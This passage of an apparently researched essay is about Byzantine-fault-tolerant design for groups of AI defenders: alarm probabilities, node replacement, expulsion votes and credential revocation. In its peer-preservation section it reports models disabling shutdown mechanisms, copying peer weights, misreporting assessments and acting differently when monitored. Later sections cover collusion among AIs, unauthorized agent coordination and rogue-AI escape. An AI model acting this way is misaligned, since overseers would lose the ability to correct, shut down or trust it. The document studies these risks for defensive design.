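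In one experiment, three faulty nodes in a peer-to-peer email system falsely denied having a stored item. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the email system restored the item from its archive. This checking takes a lot of computation. File servers with two witnesses each handled only about a third of their normal load, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. They came close to full speed on short bursts of requests by postponing audits until quieter periods. A group of AI defenders would need similar extra computation, since replaying a defender's work means running its model again.

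Replay also requires the software to always give the same output for the same input. For programs that use random numbers, Haeberlen and colleagues record the starting value of the random-number generator. AI models often choose among possible answers at random, and small differences in the order of calculations can change their output too, so the designer of a defender would have to control both.

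These logs can reveal broken rules but not bad judgment. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The log proves what the station reported, but only other stations or a satellite image can show the actual wind speed. In another example, users of a shared storage network may declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing exploits the system without breaking any rule.

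Replay can't reveal a flaw that training left in an AI defender, a difficulty that the weather station doesn't have. The trusted copy used for replay contains the same trained model, so it repeats the same bad judgment and matches the log exactly. Replay would reveal that an intruder had replaced D's model or altered its votes, but the auditor needs test cases and outcomes to find a flaw left by training.

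PeerReview also detects a fault only after it has affected a sound node. The evidence may therefore arrive too late to prevent irreversible damage.

### From alarms to a probability

An intruder who controls D might follow every voting rule for weeks. The first signs would be indirect, such as logins at odd hours or connections to unfamiliar machines. A monitor for these signs will sometimes flag a sound defender, so an alarm makes it more likely that D is faulty but doesn't prove it.

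Suppose that 1% of defenders in D's position are faulty, and that at each check the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 such defenders, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those set off an alarm. The other 9,900 are sound, and 495 of those set off an alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms come from faulty defenders, so after one alarm the probability that D is faulty is about 15%.

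The odds that the defender is faulty start at 1 to 99, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18. After two alarms the probability of a fault is 77%, and after three it is 98%. A check without an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, so one such check after the first alarm lowers the probability from 15% to about 2%.

These figures assume that a sound defender's false alarms are independent, but often they won't be. If a software update has changed D's normal traffic, the same harmless cause may set off the monitor at every check. If the first alarm is certain to repeat whether or not D is faulty, three alarms are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability that D is faulty stays at 15%. In a milder case, a sound defender that has set off one false alarm has a 50% chance of setting off another at each of the next two checks, while a faulty defender still has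 a 90% chance. Each later alarm then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.8, and the probability rises to 25% after two alarms and 37% after three. Confirming an alarm with a different kind of evidence, such as a set of test cases, is therefore better than waiting for the same monitor to repeat it.

False alarms also become more common as the number of defenders grows. With seven sound defenders and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 30% of checks will wrongly flag at least one.

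### A rule for replacing compromised machines

The most developed version of this reasoning comes from network security. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, a system that runs copies of an online service on several machines and decides when to replace a copy that an intruder may have taken over.

Each machine, or node, is healthy, compromised or crashed. A crash is easy to notice because the node stops reporting. A controller on the node cannot see directly whether the node is healthy or compromised, so it keeps a running probability of compromise, called its belief. At each step it counts the alerts from an intrusion detection system, gives more weight to the serious ones, and updates its belief in two stages. Leaving crashes aside, it first allows for what may have happened since the last step:

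p = (1 − r)b + a(1 − b)

Here b is the old belief, a is the chance that an intruder compromises a healthy node during one step, and r is the chance that a routine software update cleans a compromised one. If the controller has just replaced the node's software, p is simply a. It then takes account of the alerts it has observed, o:

new belief = p Z(o | compromised) / [p Z(o | compromised) + (1 − p) Z(o | healthy)]

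Z(o | compromised) is the probability of seeing those alerts on a compromised node, and Z(o | healthy) is the same for a healthy node. This calculation repeats the one from the alarm example at every step, with a starting probability that changes over time. The experiments with TOLERANCE assumed a 10% chance of compromise per step. Starting from 10%, one alarm from the monitor in the example would raise the belief to 67%, compared with 15% when starting from 1%.

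The controller then either waits or replaces the node's software. Replacement costs 1 unit, and leaving a compromised node in place costs η units per step. If W is the expected future cost that the controller avoids by acting now, replacement is the better choice when 1 ≤ ηb + W, or

b ≥ (1 − W)/η

The experiments used η = 2. Since W is never negative, a belief of 50% is always enough to justify replacement, and a lower one may be.

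Hammar and Stadler prove that the best rule is to replace the node once the belief reaches a single threshold. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because W depends on the belief, and the best policy could be to replace the node at 40% and at 80% but not at 60%. Their proof shows that the beliefs at which replacement is best form a single interval that includes certainty of compromise, so it runs from some threshold up to 1. The proof requires, among other conditions, that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion. If the system also replaces every node on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next scheduled replacement approaches, because a compromised node will soon be replaced anyway.

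The result makes good rules much easier to compute. One method that searches only thresholds found nearly optimal ones in under 15 minutes, while an exact method that doesn't use the result had not finished after 10,000 minutes in the case without scheduled replacements.

A second controller manages the whole group. It collects the beliefs from all the nodes, drops any node that stops reporting, and adds a new one when the expected number of healthy nodes falls too low.

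Hammar and Stadler tested the system on 13 servers against ten types of intrusion, each aimed at a different version of the service. Some versions had weak passwords, which the attacker guessed by trying many combinations, and others had known software flaws. After breaking in, the attacker chose at random between behaving normally, staying silent and sending random messages. The controllers had learned from 25,000 samples what alerts to expect. The table gives the results for groups that started with six nodes. In these tests, the systems with scheduled replacement carried it out every 15 one-minute steps.

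| Policy | Share of time with a tolerable number of failed nodes | Average minutes from compromise to replacement | Share of time spent on replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.47 | 7% |
| Fixed schedule | 98% | 5.96 | 6.5% |
| Fixed schedule, adding nodes after many alerts | 99% | 5.02 | 6% |
| No replacement | 16% | never | 0% |

Acting on belief cut the delay to about a quarter of that under a fixed schedule, with nearly the same number of replacements. It barely improved availability, because a 15-minute schedule already kept the service running almost all the time. With a 25-minute schedule, availability fell to 95% and the average delay rose to about eight minutes, while TOLERANCE performed as before.

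TOLERANCE assumes that intrusions on different nodes are independent, which Hammar and Stadler justify by spreading the nodes geographically and running different software on them. This assumption is less safe for AI defenders, because models from different suppliers often share weaknesses. If an attacker takes over B with a trick that works on its model, and C runs the same model, the group should immediately raise its estimate of the probability that C is compromised. If that estimate rises from 1% to 30%, a single alarm would then take it to 89%. A controller that treated C separately would still start from 1%, and the same alarm would take it to only 15%.

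In the experiments, the system also lost very little by replacing a healthy node, because it started a fresh copy of the service and loaded its data from the other nodes. Removing a sound defender, however, could leave the group without its only expert on part of the power grid. The alerts also concerned intrusions, and a defender with a hidden aim left by training could do harm without any break-in for the system to detect.

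TOLERANCE also depends on a protected part of each machine, where the controller and the detection system run and which the attacker can't reach. This part numbers the node's messages, which prevents a compromised node from sending conflicting ones, so TOLERANCE needs only 2f + 1 nodes plus one for each replacement in progress, instead of 3f + 1. A defender's monitor would need the same protection, or whoever took over the defender could silence the monitor.

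### Attackers who raise false alarms

If a system replaces nodes in response to alerts, an attacker can set off false alarms until it replaces healthy ones. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats the problem as a game in which the attacker, at each step, either tries to compromise the node or generates false alerts. The analysis assumes the worst about what the attacker knows, including that it can see everything the controller sees.

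Against any fixed attacker strategy, the controller still does best by replacing a node once its belief that the node is compromised passes a threshold, though the threshold depends on the strategy. Hammar also computed an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In tests starting with nine nodes, replacements took up 5% of the time under the equilibrium rule. They took up 7% under a rule tuned to a different, non-adaptive attacker, because false alarms could trigger unnecessary replacements. Both rules kept the service available almost all the time and replaced compromised nodes after about 1.4 minutes. Like the earlier work, this analysis assumes that intrusions are independent.

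The equilibrium rule loses much of its advantage when the monitor can hardly distinguish a real intrusion from a false alarm. A fixed replacement schedule can then be the best choice. It also limits how long an intrusion can last if it sets off no alarm. This is a reason to give each AI defender a clean restart and fresh test cases at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. The restart can remove an intruder, and the tests may reveal a flaw in the model.

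### What to do with middling evidence

Removing a sound defender weakens the monitoring of its three areas and may silence a useful dissenter, and its replacement could be worse. Keeping a faulty one leaves it with its vote and its access. The group can take several smaller steps before it has to choose between these two risks.

The auditor can watch a defender more closely by giving it more test cases and having its witnesses replay every vote. The group can narrow the defender's powers, for example by requiring a second defender's approval before it cuts off any machine. A stronger step is to suspend its vote and powers while it continues to receive data. It can still record the votes it would have cast, and the auditor can compare them with later outcomes.

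The table gives each step two invented losses, one if the defender is sound and one if it is faulty. The last column shows when that step has the lowest expected loss.

| Step | Cost if sound | Cost if faulty | Best when the probability of a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 100 | below 2% |
| Closer audit | 1 | 60 | 2% to 9% |
| Narrower powers | 4 | 30 | 9% to 29% |
| Suspension | 12 | 10 | 29% to 83% |
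| Removal | 50 | 2 | above 83% |

With these figures, one alarm about D (a 15% chance that it is faulty) justifies narrowing its powers, two independent alarms (77%) justify suspending it, and three (98%) justify removing it. If the alarms partly share a cause, as in the milder case above, three of them raise the chance to only 37%, which justifies suspension at most.

A group that could only keep or remove a defender would have to remove it once the probability that it was faulty reached 34%. About two of every three defenders removed at that probability would be sound. The thresholds for action depend entirely on how much harm each wrong decision would do, so the designer should estimate that harm separately for each defender and set the thresholds before an attack. A faulty defender that checks DNA orders could do more damage than one that watches payments, which would justify acting on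 weaker evidence.

Suspension is also risky, because an attacker could stage false alarms about several sound defenders at once. TOLERANCE limits how many nodes it replaces at the same time, and a defense system needs a similar limit on suspensions. Suppose a group has seven defenders, one of them Byzantine, and needs five votes for a decision. It can still reach decisions after suspending one sound defender, but if it suspended two, the Byzantine one could block every decision by staying silent.

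## Vote the defender out and make the decision stick

A suspended defender is still a member and may get its vote back. Expelling D takes a membership vote. The designer has to decide in advance how many defenders it takes to open a case against a member and how many it takes to expel one. The designer also has to make sure that the power grid stops accepting D's commands once D is expelled.

### Three to accuse, five to expel

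If at most f defenders are Byzantine, any f + 1 accusers include at least one honest defender. For the seven defenders with f = 2, an inquiry therefore requires three accusers, so two liars cannot open one by themselves. Three accusations are weak proof of a fault, because two accusers may be lying and the third may be honestly mistaken. They are still enough to justify an inquiry, which subjects a sound defender to little more than some extra test cases and a replay of its logs. One accuser is enough if it holds two conflicting votes signed by the accused, since anyone can check those.

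Expulsion should take a full quorum of five. Suppose D is Byzantine and B is its ally. The five honest defenders, A, C, E, F and G, can then just expel D if they all vote for it. D's own vote makes no difference, because only votes in favor count toward the five. A lower threshold would make it easier to expel a liar, but also easier for liars to expel a sound defender:

| Votes needed to expel | Honest defenders that may fail to vote against a liar with one ally | Honest defenders that two liars must mislead to expel a sound one |
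|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | expulsion impossible | 4 |

A threshold of four can also produce two conflicting member lists. Suppose A and C sign a new list that leaves out F, while E and G sign one that leaves out A. If B and D sign both, each list has four signatures, and the system splits into two groups that disagree about who may vote. Requiring five votes prevents this for the same reason it prevents conflicting orders about the hospitals.

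The threshold should stay at five whoever is on trial, even if the accused is barred from voting on its own case. With D barred, four votes would be enough if only one of the other six were Byzantine, but the group doesn't yet know whether the accused is Byzantine. If B and D are liars who have accused A, both are among the six voters, and a threshold of four lets them expel A by misleading two honest defenders instead of three.

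Existing systems require different numbers of members to agree on a removal. *Worm-IT* (Correia, Neves and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that keeps a group of computers working together while an attacker controls some of them. It needs 2f + 1 members, or five out of seven, to decide on a new membership. Rampart, an older system described in *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter, 1994), has a lower threshold. A member eventually loses its place once f + 1 honest members, or three out of seven, keep requesting its removal. This lower threshold was more suitable for Rampart than it would be for a group of AI defenders. Rampart's servers were identical programs that gave the same output for the same input, so sound servers had no differences of judgment, and a removed server could apply to rejoin.

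Rampart also handles a group that grows during a removal. Three requests are enough in a group of seven, but a group of ten needs four, so three newcomers could prevent a faulty member's removal. Honest members therefore repeat their requests each time the membership changes, and they can block all admissions until the removal is complete. The seven defenders also need to block admissions during a removal. If an eighth defender joined during the vote on D, the threshold would rise to six, and the five honest votes would no longer be enough.

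Changing the membership need not take long. *The Rampart Toolkit for Building High-Integrity Services* (Reiter, 1995) reports that a change took about 200 milliseconds in a group of four, on workstations of the time. AI defenders would spend far longer examining the evidence.

### How wrongful expulsions break the group

Suppose B and D stage a series of false alarms about A and persuade C, E and F that A is faulty. The group expels A with five votes. Of the six defenders that remain, B and D are faulty, but a group of six can tolerate only one Byzantine fault.

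If the group lowers the threshold to four, the usual minimum for six members and one fault, B and D can make two conflicting orders valid whenever the four honest defenders split evenly. If the threshold stays at five, the group cannot issue conflicting orders, but B and D can block every decision, including their own expulsion, by staying silent, because only four honest votes remain.

A correct expulsion has the opposite effect. If the group removes D, the remaining six include only one liar, B, and one is the most that a group of six can tolerate.

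Once two liars have expelled one member, they may find it easier to expel the next. The table applies if the group sets the lowest safe threshold for its new size after each expulsion and B and D remain members.

| Members | Byzantine faults the group can survive | Votes needed | Honest defenders that B and D must mislead to expel another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
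| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

After four wrongful expulsions, B and D control the group without help. Worm-IT recalculates f this way for each new membership. Correia and colleagues warn that in earlier systems, including Rampart, attackers could get sound members removed until the group had more faults than it could survive.

A designer can slow a purge by keeping the threshold at five and forbidding a second expulsion until a successor takes the empty seat. Even if someone got around the ban, B and D would have to mislead three honest defenders to expel the fourth honest one. But while the seat is empty, two liars can stop the group from acting at all by staying silent, so the designer has to choose between a group that may act wrongly and one that may freeze. For large steps that are hard to reverse, freezing is usually less dangerous, provided that people can take over.

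### Slowing a sound defender until the others expel it

An attacker may be able to get sound defenders expelled without corrupting any of them. Castro and Liskov (1999) made this criticism of Rampart and a similar system, SecureRing, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Both systems removed members that failed to respond, so an attacker could delay a sound member, or its messages, until the others classed it as faulty and expelled it. Castro and Liskov note that this is generally easier than taking control of a sound member.

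Because a slow member can look like a failed one, a group that waits for every silent member may wait forever. Rampart avoided this by treating unresponsive members as corrupt and removing them, though Reiter acknowledged that the group might lose honest members this way. His guarantee that corrupt members cannot expel honest ones does not cover attacks that delay messages between honest members.

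No choice of time limit avoids the problem entirely. Correia and colleagues explain that a long limit delays recovery when an important member really has crashed, while a short one lets an attacker get healthy members removed by causing brief delays. Suppose defenders have one second to vote. An attacker could make A appear to have crashed by flooding its network connection for a few seconds. With a ten-minute limit, the attacker would have to keep up the flood for much longer, but a real crash would also hold up the group for ten minutes.

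Castro and Liskov's protocol has one computer lead the group at a time. If the leader seems to have failed, the others move on to the next in a fixed order. The protocol doesn't expel slow members, so the former leader keeps its vote. A wrong guess about the leader therefore delays the group but cannot make it issue conflicting decisions. The group may still make no progress unless message delays stay within bounds in the long run.

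In Worm-IT, each computer contains a small secure component, and these components communicate over their own private network with known delays. They carry out the few steps in which the members agree on a value. The group has no leader whose failure could stop it, so members don't need to guess whether one has crashed. The whole system depends on the components being secure. A group of defenders could use the same design, but whoever builds and maintains the components would gain power over the vote.

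An AI defender that responds late should lose any special role or, at most, be suspended until it is reachable again. Expelling it should require evidence about what it did. A faulty defender could exploit this leniency by staying slow on purpose, but the design already allows for two silent members.

### Whether an AI defender would vote against a peer

Counting honest votes assumes that an honest defender will vote to expel a peer when the evidence justifies it. Experiments on current AI models give some reason to doubt this.

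*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). In invented company settings, each model had to assess another model's work or manage the files that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. In one task, the peer's answers were bad enough to fail a benchmark, and failure meant retirement. The instructions didn't mention protecting anyone, and the model learned only how it and the peer had worked together.

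All eight models sometimes protected the peer, mainly by giving misleading assessments, disabling the shutdown mechanism, following instructions only when they expected monitoring, or copying the peer's weights to another server. They protected even peers with a record of poor cooperation, though more often when the record was good. Rates were as high as 99%.

That maximum comes from one model in one kind of task, and the models behaved quite differently. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with seven of the models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. GLM 4.7 most consistently gave misleading assessments, according to Gizmodo. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical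 and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is much less dangerous in a membership vote because the auditor can see and plan for it.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The study's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause harm. Kahn also describes work at Google DeepMind on why models resist their own shutdown. That resistance almost disappeared when the researchers removed prompt language stressing the importance of the goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

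A 2026 replication supports the direction of the result but not its size. It covered five of the eight models, and in most scenarios they again protected peers more often when the relationship had been better. Rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its setup unchanged and also got results that differed from its first ones, so Google may have altered the model in between. The replication's main text lists 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, but its table of settings lists 100.

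The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. In the four models tested this way, protection of humans and of AI peers did not differ significantly. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits this result better than a special loyalty among AI systems, but it would spoil a membership vote just as much.

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some models complied fully, while others overrode the decision or refused to take part. Mentioning a peer also made some models more likely to resist their own shutdown. The rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. An accused defender doesn't affect the vote count by resisting its own expulsion, but it might resist the order when it arrives.

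None of these experiments involved a membership vote. Each tested one model with direct influence over a peer's fate, and no other voters. Even a modest reluctance would matter in a vote, though, because the quorum leaves so little room. Suppose each honest defender has some chance of shielding D whatever the evidence shows, and that these chances are independent:

| Chance that an honest defender shields D | Expulsion succeeds if D is the only liar | Expulsion succeeds if D has one ally |
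|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 59% |
| 30% | 42% | 17% |

If several defenders run the same model, they may well shield D together, so the figures for a real group could be quite different.

The designer can try to separate judging the evidence from deciding on expulsion. Each defender would receive a file of evidence without the accused's name or work history and answer a narrow question, such as whether the logged output matches the replay. A fixed rule would then expel the accused if five defenders reached the same finding against it. Models were most protective of peers with a good record, so hiding that record may help. The group could also promise to keep an expelled defender's weights in storage, so that voting against it would not destroy it. Neither measure has direct experimental support for membership votes, and a capable model might guess whom a file describes.

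The auditor should therefore run mock expulsion cases with known answers, mixed in with real ones, and measure how often each model shields a guilty peer. The tests need to cover several kinds of behavior. In the replication, the total amount of protective behavior in one open model, OLMo-3-7B, hardly changed over the later stages of training, but the model copied weights less often and behaved differently under monitoring more often. A test for weight copying alone would have falsely shown an improvement. The auditor also has to repeat the tests after every model update, as the changed results for Gemini 3 Flash show.

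### When honest defenders fail to agree

Even defenders willing to expel D may never reach a joint decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of AI agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if at least two-thirds voted to stop and all honest agents held the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with. The task should have been easy, because no agent had any reason to prefer one number over another.

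In 600 runs with no Byzantine agents, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of rounds before agreeing, and they rarely agreed on a wrong value. Adding Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones lowered the success rate further, even though the Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different members.

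A warning alone had a similar effect. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that liars might be present and 75.4% when they didn't, though every agent was honest in both cases. This complicates a membership vote, because defenders who are asked to vote learn that one of them may be a liar.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a partial remedy. They used 15 honest agents running a small Llama model and added Byzantine agents that pushed their proposals toward the high or low end of the range. The agents often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of them were Byzantine, where the classical theory guarantees that a suitable procedure exists. The researchers then placed a fixed filter between the agents. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, ordinary software sorted them and discarded some of the highest and lowest.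 In one test it discarded six from each end:

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. The attacker was also easy to filter out because it proposed extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed moderate values might evade it. Both studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may agree more reliably.

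This kind of filter cannot help with a yes-or-no vote, which has no extreme values to discard. But the experiment supports leaving coordination to ordinary software. The protocol should send the defenders one exact proposal, such as "expel D from member list 12", and collect one signed answer from each by a deadline. The models would judge the evidence, and fixed code would count the answers and announce the result, so the defenders would not have to negotiate.

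Ending the negotiation also limits the opposite failure, in which honest defenders yield to a majority without checking its case. The agents in both number games were told to move toward what most others proposed, which is sensible when any number will do. In an expulsion, the same habit would let three accusers win over two undecided defenders and reach five votes. A small study mentioned earlier found that discussion could lead groups of models to agree confidently on false claims. Only the signed first votes should therefore count toward an expulsion. If the defenders then discuss the case and vote again, the auditor can see who changed sides and ask what evidence changed their minds.

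### Whether the defenders would collude

Some critics doubt that a group of very capable AIs could police itself, because its members might secretly cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler argued in 2022 that people can avoid such collusion by designing the arrangement to prevent it. He was mainly concerned with systems that answer questions and check one another's answers. He listed conditions that make collusion harder, but the seven defenders meet only some of them.

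| Condition that hinders collusion | How far the seven defenders meet it |
|---|---|
| Success needs many participants | Five must cooperate to expel a member, but three can block an expulsion |
| One defector ruins the plan | True of an expulsion with exactly five votes, but not of a blockade by four or more |
| Members differ in design, history and aims | Depends on how the designer fills the seats |
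| Members can communicate only through narrow channels | Defenders have to exchange reports and votes |
| Each decision is a single move, with little chance to observe the others | Defenders vote repeatedly and see the results |
| Members lack shared knowledge of their situation | Defenders of the same area share much of it |

Drexler's case is therefore weaker for defenders than for the question-answering systems he had in mind. A designer can strengthen it by keeping ballots secret until all are in, and by allowing messages only in fixed formats and through channels that the auditor can read. Drexler also suggests rerunning a system from a saved state with altered inputs. An auditor could do this to see whether C still defends D when the evidence changes, or when C is told that the others hold different opinions. The restrictions also need enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked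 the company Hugging Face coordinated over a message board that nobody had authorized.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people cannot count on much smarter systems to work against each other. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, they may find a way to do it that their designers never thought of. For instance, they might predict one another's behavior and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could protect the world from stronger ones that appeared a few months later.

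He also thought it safer to build an AI that works on a narrow engineering problem than a set of AIs that watch each other for deception. An AI that monitors others has to reason about minds and lies, and he would prefer a system that never reasons about either. The same objection applies to a membership vote, where defenders must judge whether D is lying.

Drexler replied that Yudkowsky had not given an argument against his proposal. The proposal needs only some arrangements that prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute it. He said a refutation would have to show that collusion is almost unavoidable across all possible designs, and nobody had shown that. He also thought that systems with limited roles could help people build strong physical defenses before more dangerous systems appeared.

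The disagreement is partly about how capable the defenders are. A designer can build and test Drexler's conditions at today's level of ability, but they offer less assurance if the defenders can predict each other well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. The peer-preservation experiments also point to a simpler danger, which is that a model can shield a peer without any agreement with other models. Five honest defenders might each decide separately to spare D, even if communication between them were blocked.

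### Making the expulsion take effect

An expulsion order with five signatures removes D's power only when every system that used to accept D's votes, run its software or obey its commands stops doing so.

The expelled defender's vote is the easiest thing to cancel. Each configuration (the member list and its threshold) gets a number, and every signed vote includes that number. After the expulsion, the remaining defenders reject any vote that has the old number or comes from a defender not on the new list. Rampart similarly includes the current membership's number in its signed messages, and once a member learns that another has left, it ignores further messages from the departed member.

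Credentials for equipment are harder to revoke, because many separate systems may hold a copy of D's permissions. If one power station has received the expulsion order and another has not, D can still operate the second. Castro and Liskov show how to avoid this within a service that runs on several computers. The computers process every request in the same order, including requests to change access rights, so all users see a revocation take effect at the same point in the sequence. This works only for equipment that checks permissions with the service rather than relying on its own stored copy.

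Equipment that is sometimes offline could accept only credentials that expire quickly, so that D loses access even at a site that never receives the expulsion order. If each credential lasts an hour and needs five signatures to renew, D's access ends within an hour of its last renewal. Rampart also replaced its short cryptographic keys about once an hour, but for a different reason. Reiter explains that they were fast to use but only marginally secure. With hourly expiry, an attacker who blocked all renewals for an hour would lock out all seven defenders, so credentials for reading sensors could last longer than those for shutting down equipment.

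The last step is to take away D's computing power. D runs on servers, and the software that controls those servers should check the five signatures itself and then stop D's programs. No defender should be able to change that software. In the peer-preservation experiments, models disabled shutdown mechanisms they could reach and copied weights they could read. A designer can prevent both by keeping the mechanism and the weights where neither D nor its peers can reach them. The servers also have to close any connections D already has open, or D could keep using a session that began before it lost its credentials.

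D might have more power than these controls can handle, for instance because it has copied itself to other servers or taken over equipment. The other six would then have to contain it by force of ability. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, an undated essay with a simple mathematical model, estimates when they could. The essay gives each AI a single number for its capability, x. When M of the other AIs work together, their combined strength is

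S = a × M<sup>−c</sup> × (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>M</sub>)

The AIs choose the team with the largest S, and they contain the rogue if that S is greater than the rogue's capability. The number c measures how much effort is lost to coordination. At c = 0 the AIs cooperate perfectly, and at c = 1 or above a second helper adds nothing. The number a measures how easy it is to catch a rogue compared with escaping, so values above 1 favor the group and values below 1 favor the rogue.

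Suppose that D has a capability of 10, the other six have 3 each, and a = 1. With perfect cooperation, the six have a combined strength of 18 and contain D. At c = 0.5, their combined strength is 18/√6, or about 7.3, and D escapes. The six can contain D only if c is below about 0.33. At c = 0.5, it would take twelve defenders with a capability of 3 each.

These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure any real system. Nobody knows how to measure an AI's ability to resist removal on a single scale, or what values of a and c would apply. The essay's own estimates also rest on assumed ranges, with an AI going out of control 5% of the time on average and values of a that usually favor the rogue. For ten AIs of fairly similar capability, the estimated chance that one escapes control is 15% or less, with 95% confidence. If their capabilities vary much more, as they might after a long period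 of rapid improvement, a chance above 10% remains quite likely even with 200 AIs. The model also treats the AIs' capabilities as independent and leaves out rogues that hide their plans and help one another.

The designer can still change the quantities in the formula. Capping what any one defender can do keeps D's capability close to that of the others, and joint exercises may lower c. Cutoffs already in place at power stations and on D's servers would raise a, because D would have to defeat both the cutoffs and its peers. In the example with c = 0.5, the six defenders would contain D if a were above about 1.36.

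## Take the defender out without leaving its area unguarded

Expelling D leaves the group with one fewer voter and one fewer defender watching the power grid, the water supply and the DNA orders. The designer has to fill these two gaps separately, because a new member might vote without watching anything, and a stand-in might watch the water supply without having a vote. Both gaps also open temporarily whenever the group suspends a defender or restarts one for maintenance.

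### Why each absence costs two seats

The 3f + 1 rule assumes that every honest defender is available to vote. Suppose instead that up to k honest defenders may be away at once while the f Byzantine ones stay silent. Only N − f − k votes are then certain to arrive, so the threshold can be no higher than that:

q ≤ N − f − k

The condition that prevents conflicting orders is still 2q − N > f. N includes the absent defenders, because they remain on the member list and different ones may be away at different times. One quorum might vote on the hospitals while C is restarting, and another might vote on the same question while E is. Putting the highest possible threshold into this condition gives

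2(N − f − k) − N > f

so N must be greater than 3f + 2k, or

N ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, 2010) gives this rule for groups of computers that keep a service running while they restart in turn. With the trusted components that Hammar and Stadler assume, 2f + 1 + k members are enough.

The running example shows why the two extra seats are needed. Seven defenders, two of them liars, need five votes to make a decision. If C is absent, only four honest votes remain, and the liars can block every decision by staying silent. An eighth defender supplies the missing vote, but two quorums of five out of eight may share only two members, and both could be liars. The threshold therefore has to rise to six, and a ninth defender is needed to supply the sixth vote.

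Seven defenders with one honest member away can thus survive one liar but not two, which would take nine defenders. Absences use up the same margin as the honest lapses (u) in He and Yu's model. If one of seven defenders lies and another is away, the other five must all vote correctly and on time. An eighth defender would allow one lapse.

If the missing defender really is faulty, it is one of the f faulty members the system is designed to tolerate, so removing it leaves the system no weaker than planned. Sousa and colleagues therefore base their restart rules on how certain the fault is. Each computer can report another as suspected or, if it is certain, as detected. With f = 2, three reports trigger a restart. If all three are detections, at least one comes from an honest computer, so the restart begins at once. If any is only a suspicion, the accused computer may be healthy, so its restart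 waits for a time slot in which no more than k computers are out.

### Seat the successor before or after the removal

Suppose a new defender, H, is available to take D's place. The group can remove D before adding H, add H before removing D, or do both in one step.

| Order of steps | Members during the change | Votes needed | Byzantine faults the group can survive during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
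| Remove D, then seat H | 6 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Seat H, then remove D | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Swap D for H in one order | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Removing D before H arrives is safe only if D was faulty, because six defenders can tolerate one liar but not two. This order suits cases where D has signed two conflicting votes or is already doing harm, because waiting would be riskier. If the evidence against D is statistical, the group can suspend D and keep its seat until a successor is ready.

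Adding H before removing D keeps f at two throughout, provided H is sound. It also makes the expulsion harder, because eight members need six votes. If B and D are both liars, the group has exactly six honest votes, including H's, so H must examine the evidence and vote soon after it joins. D stays if H abstains. If H is also faulty, three of the eight members are liars. They cannot produce two conflicting orders, because any two quorums of six share at least four members, but they can block D's expulsion permanently.

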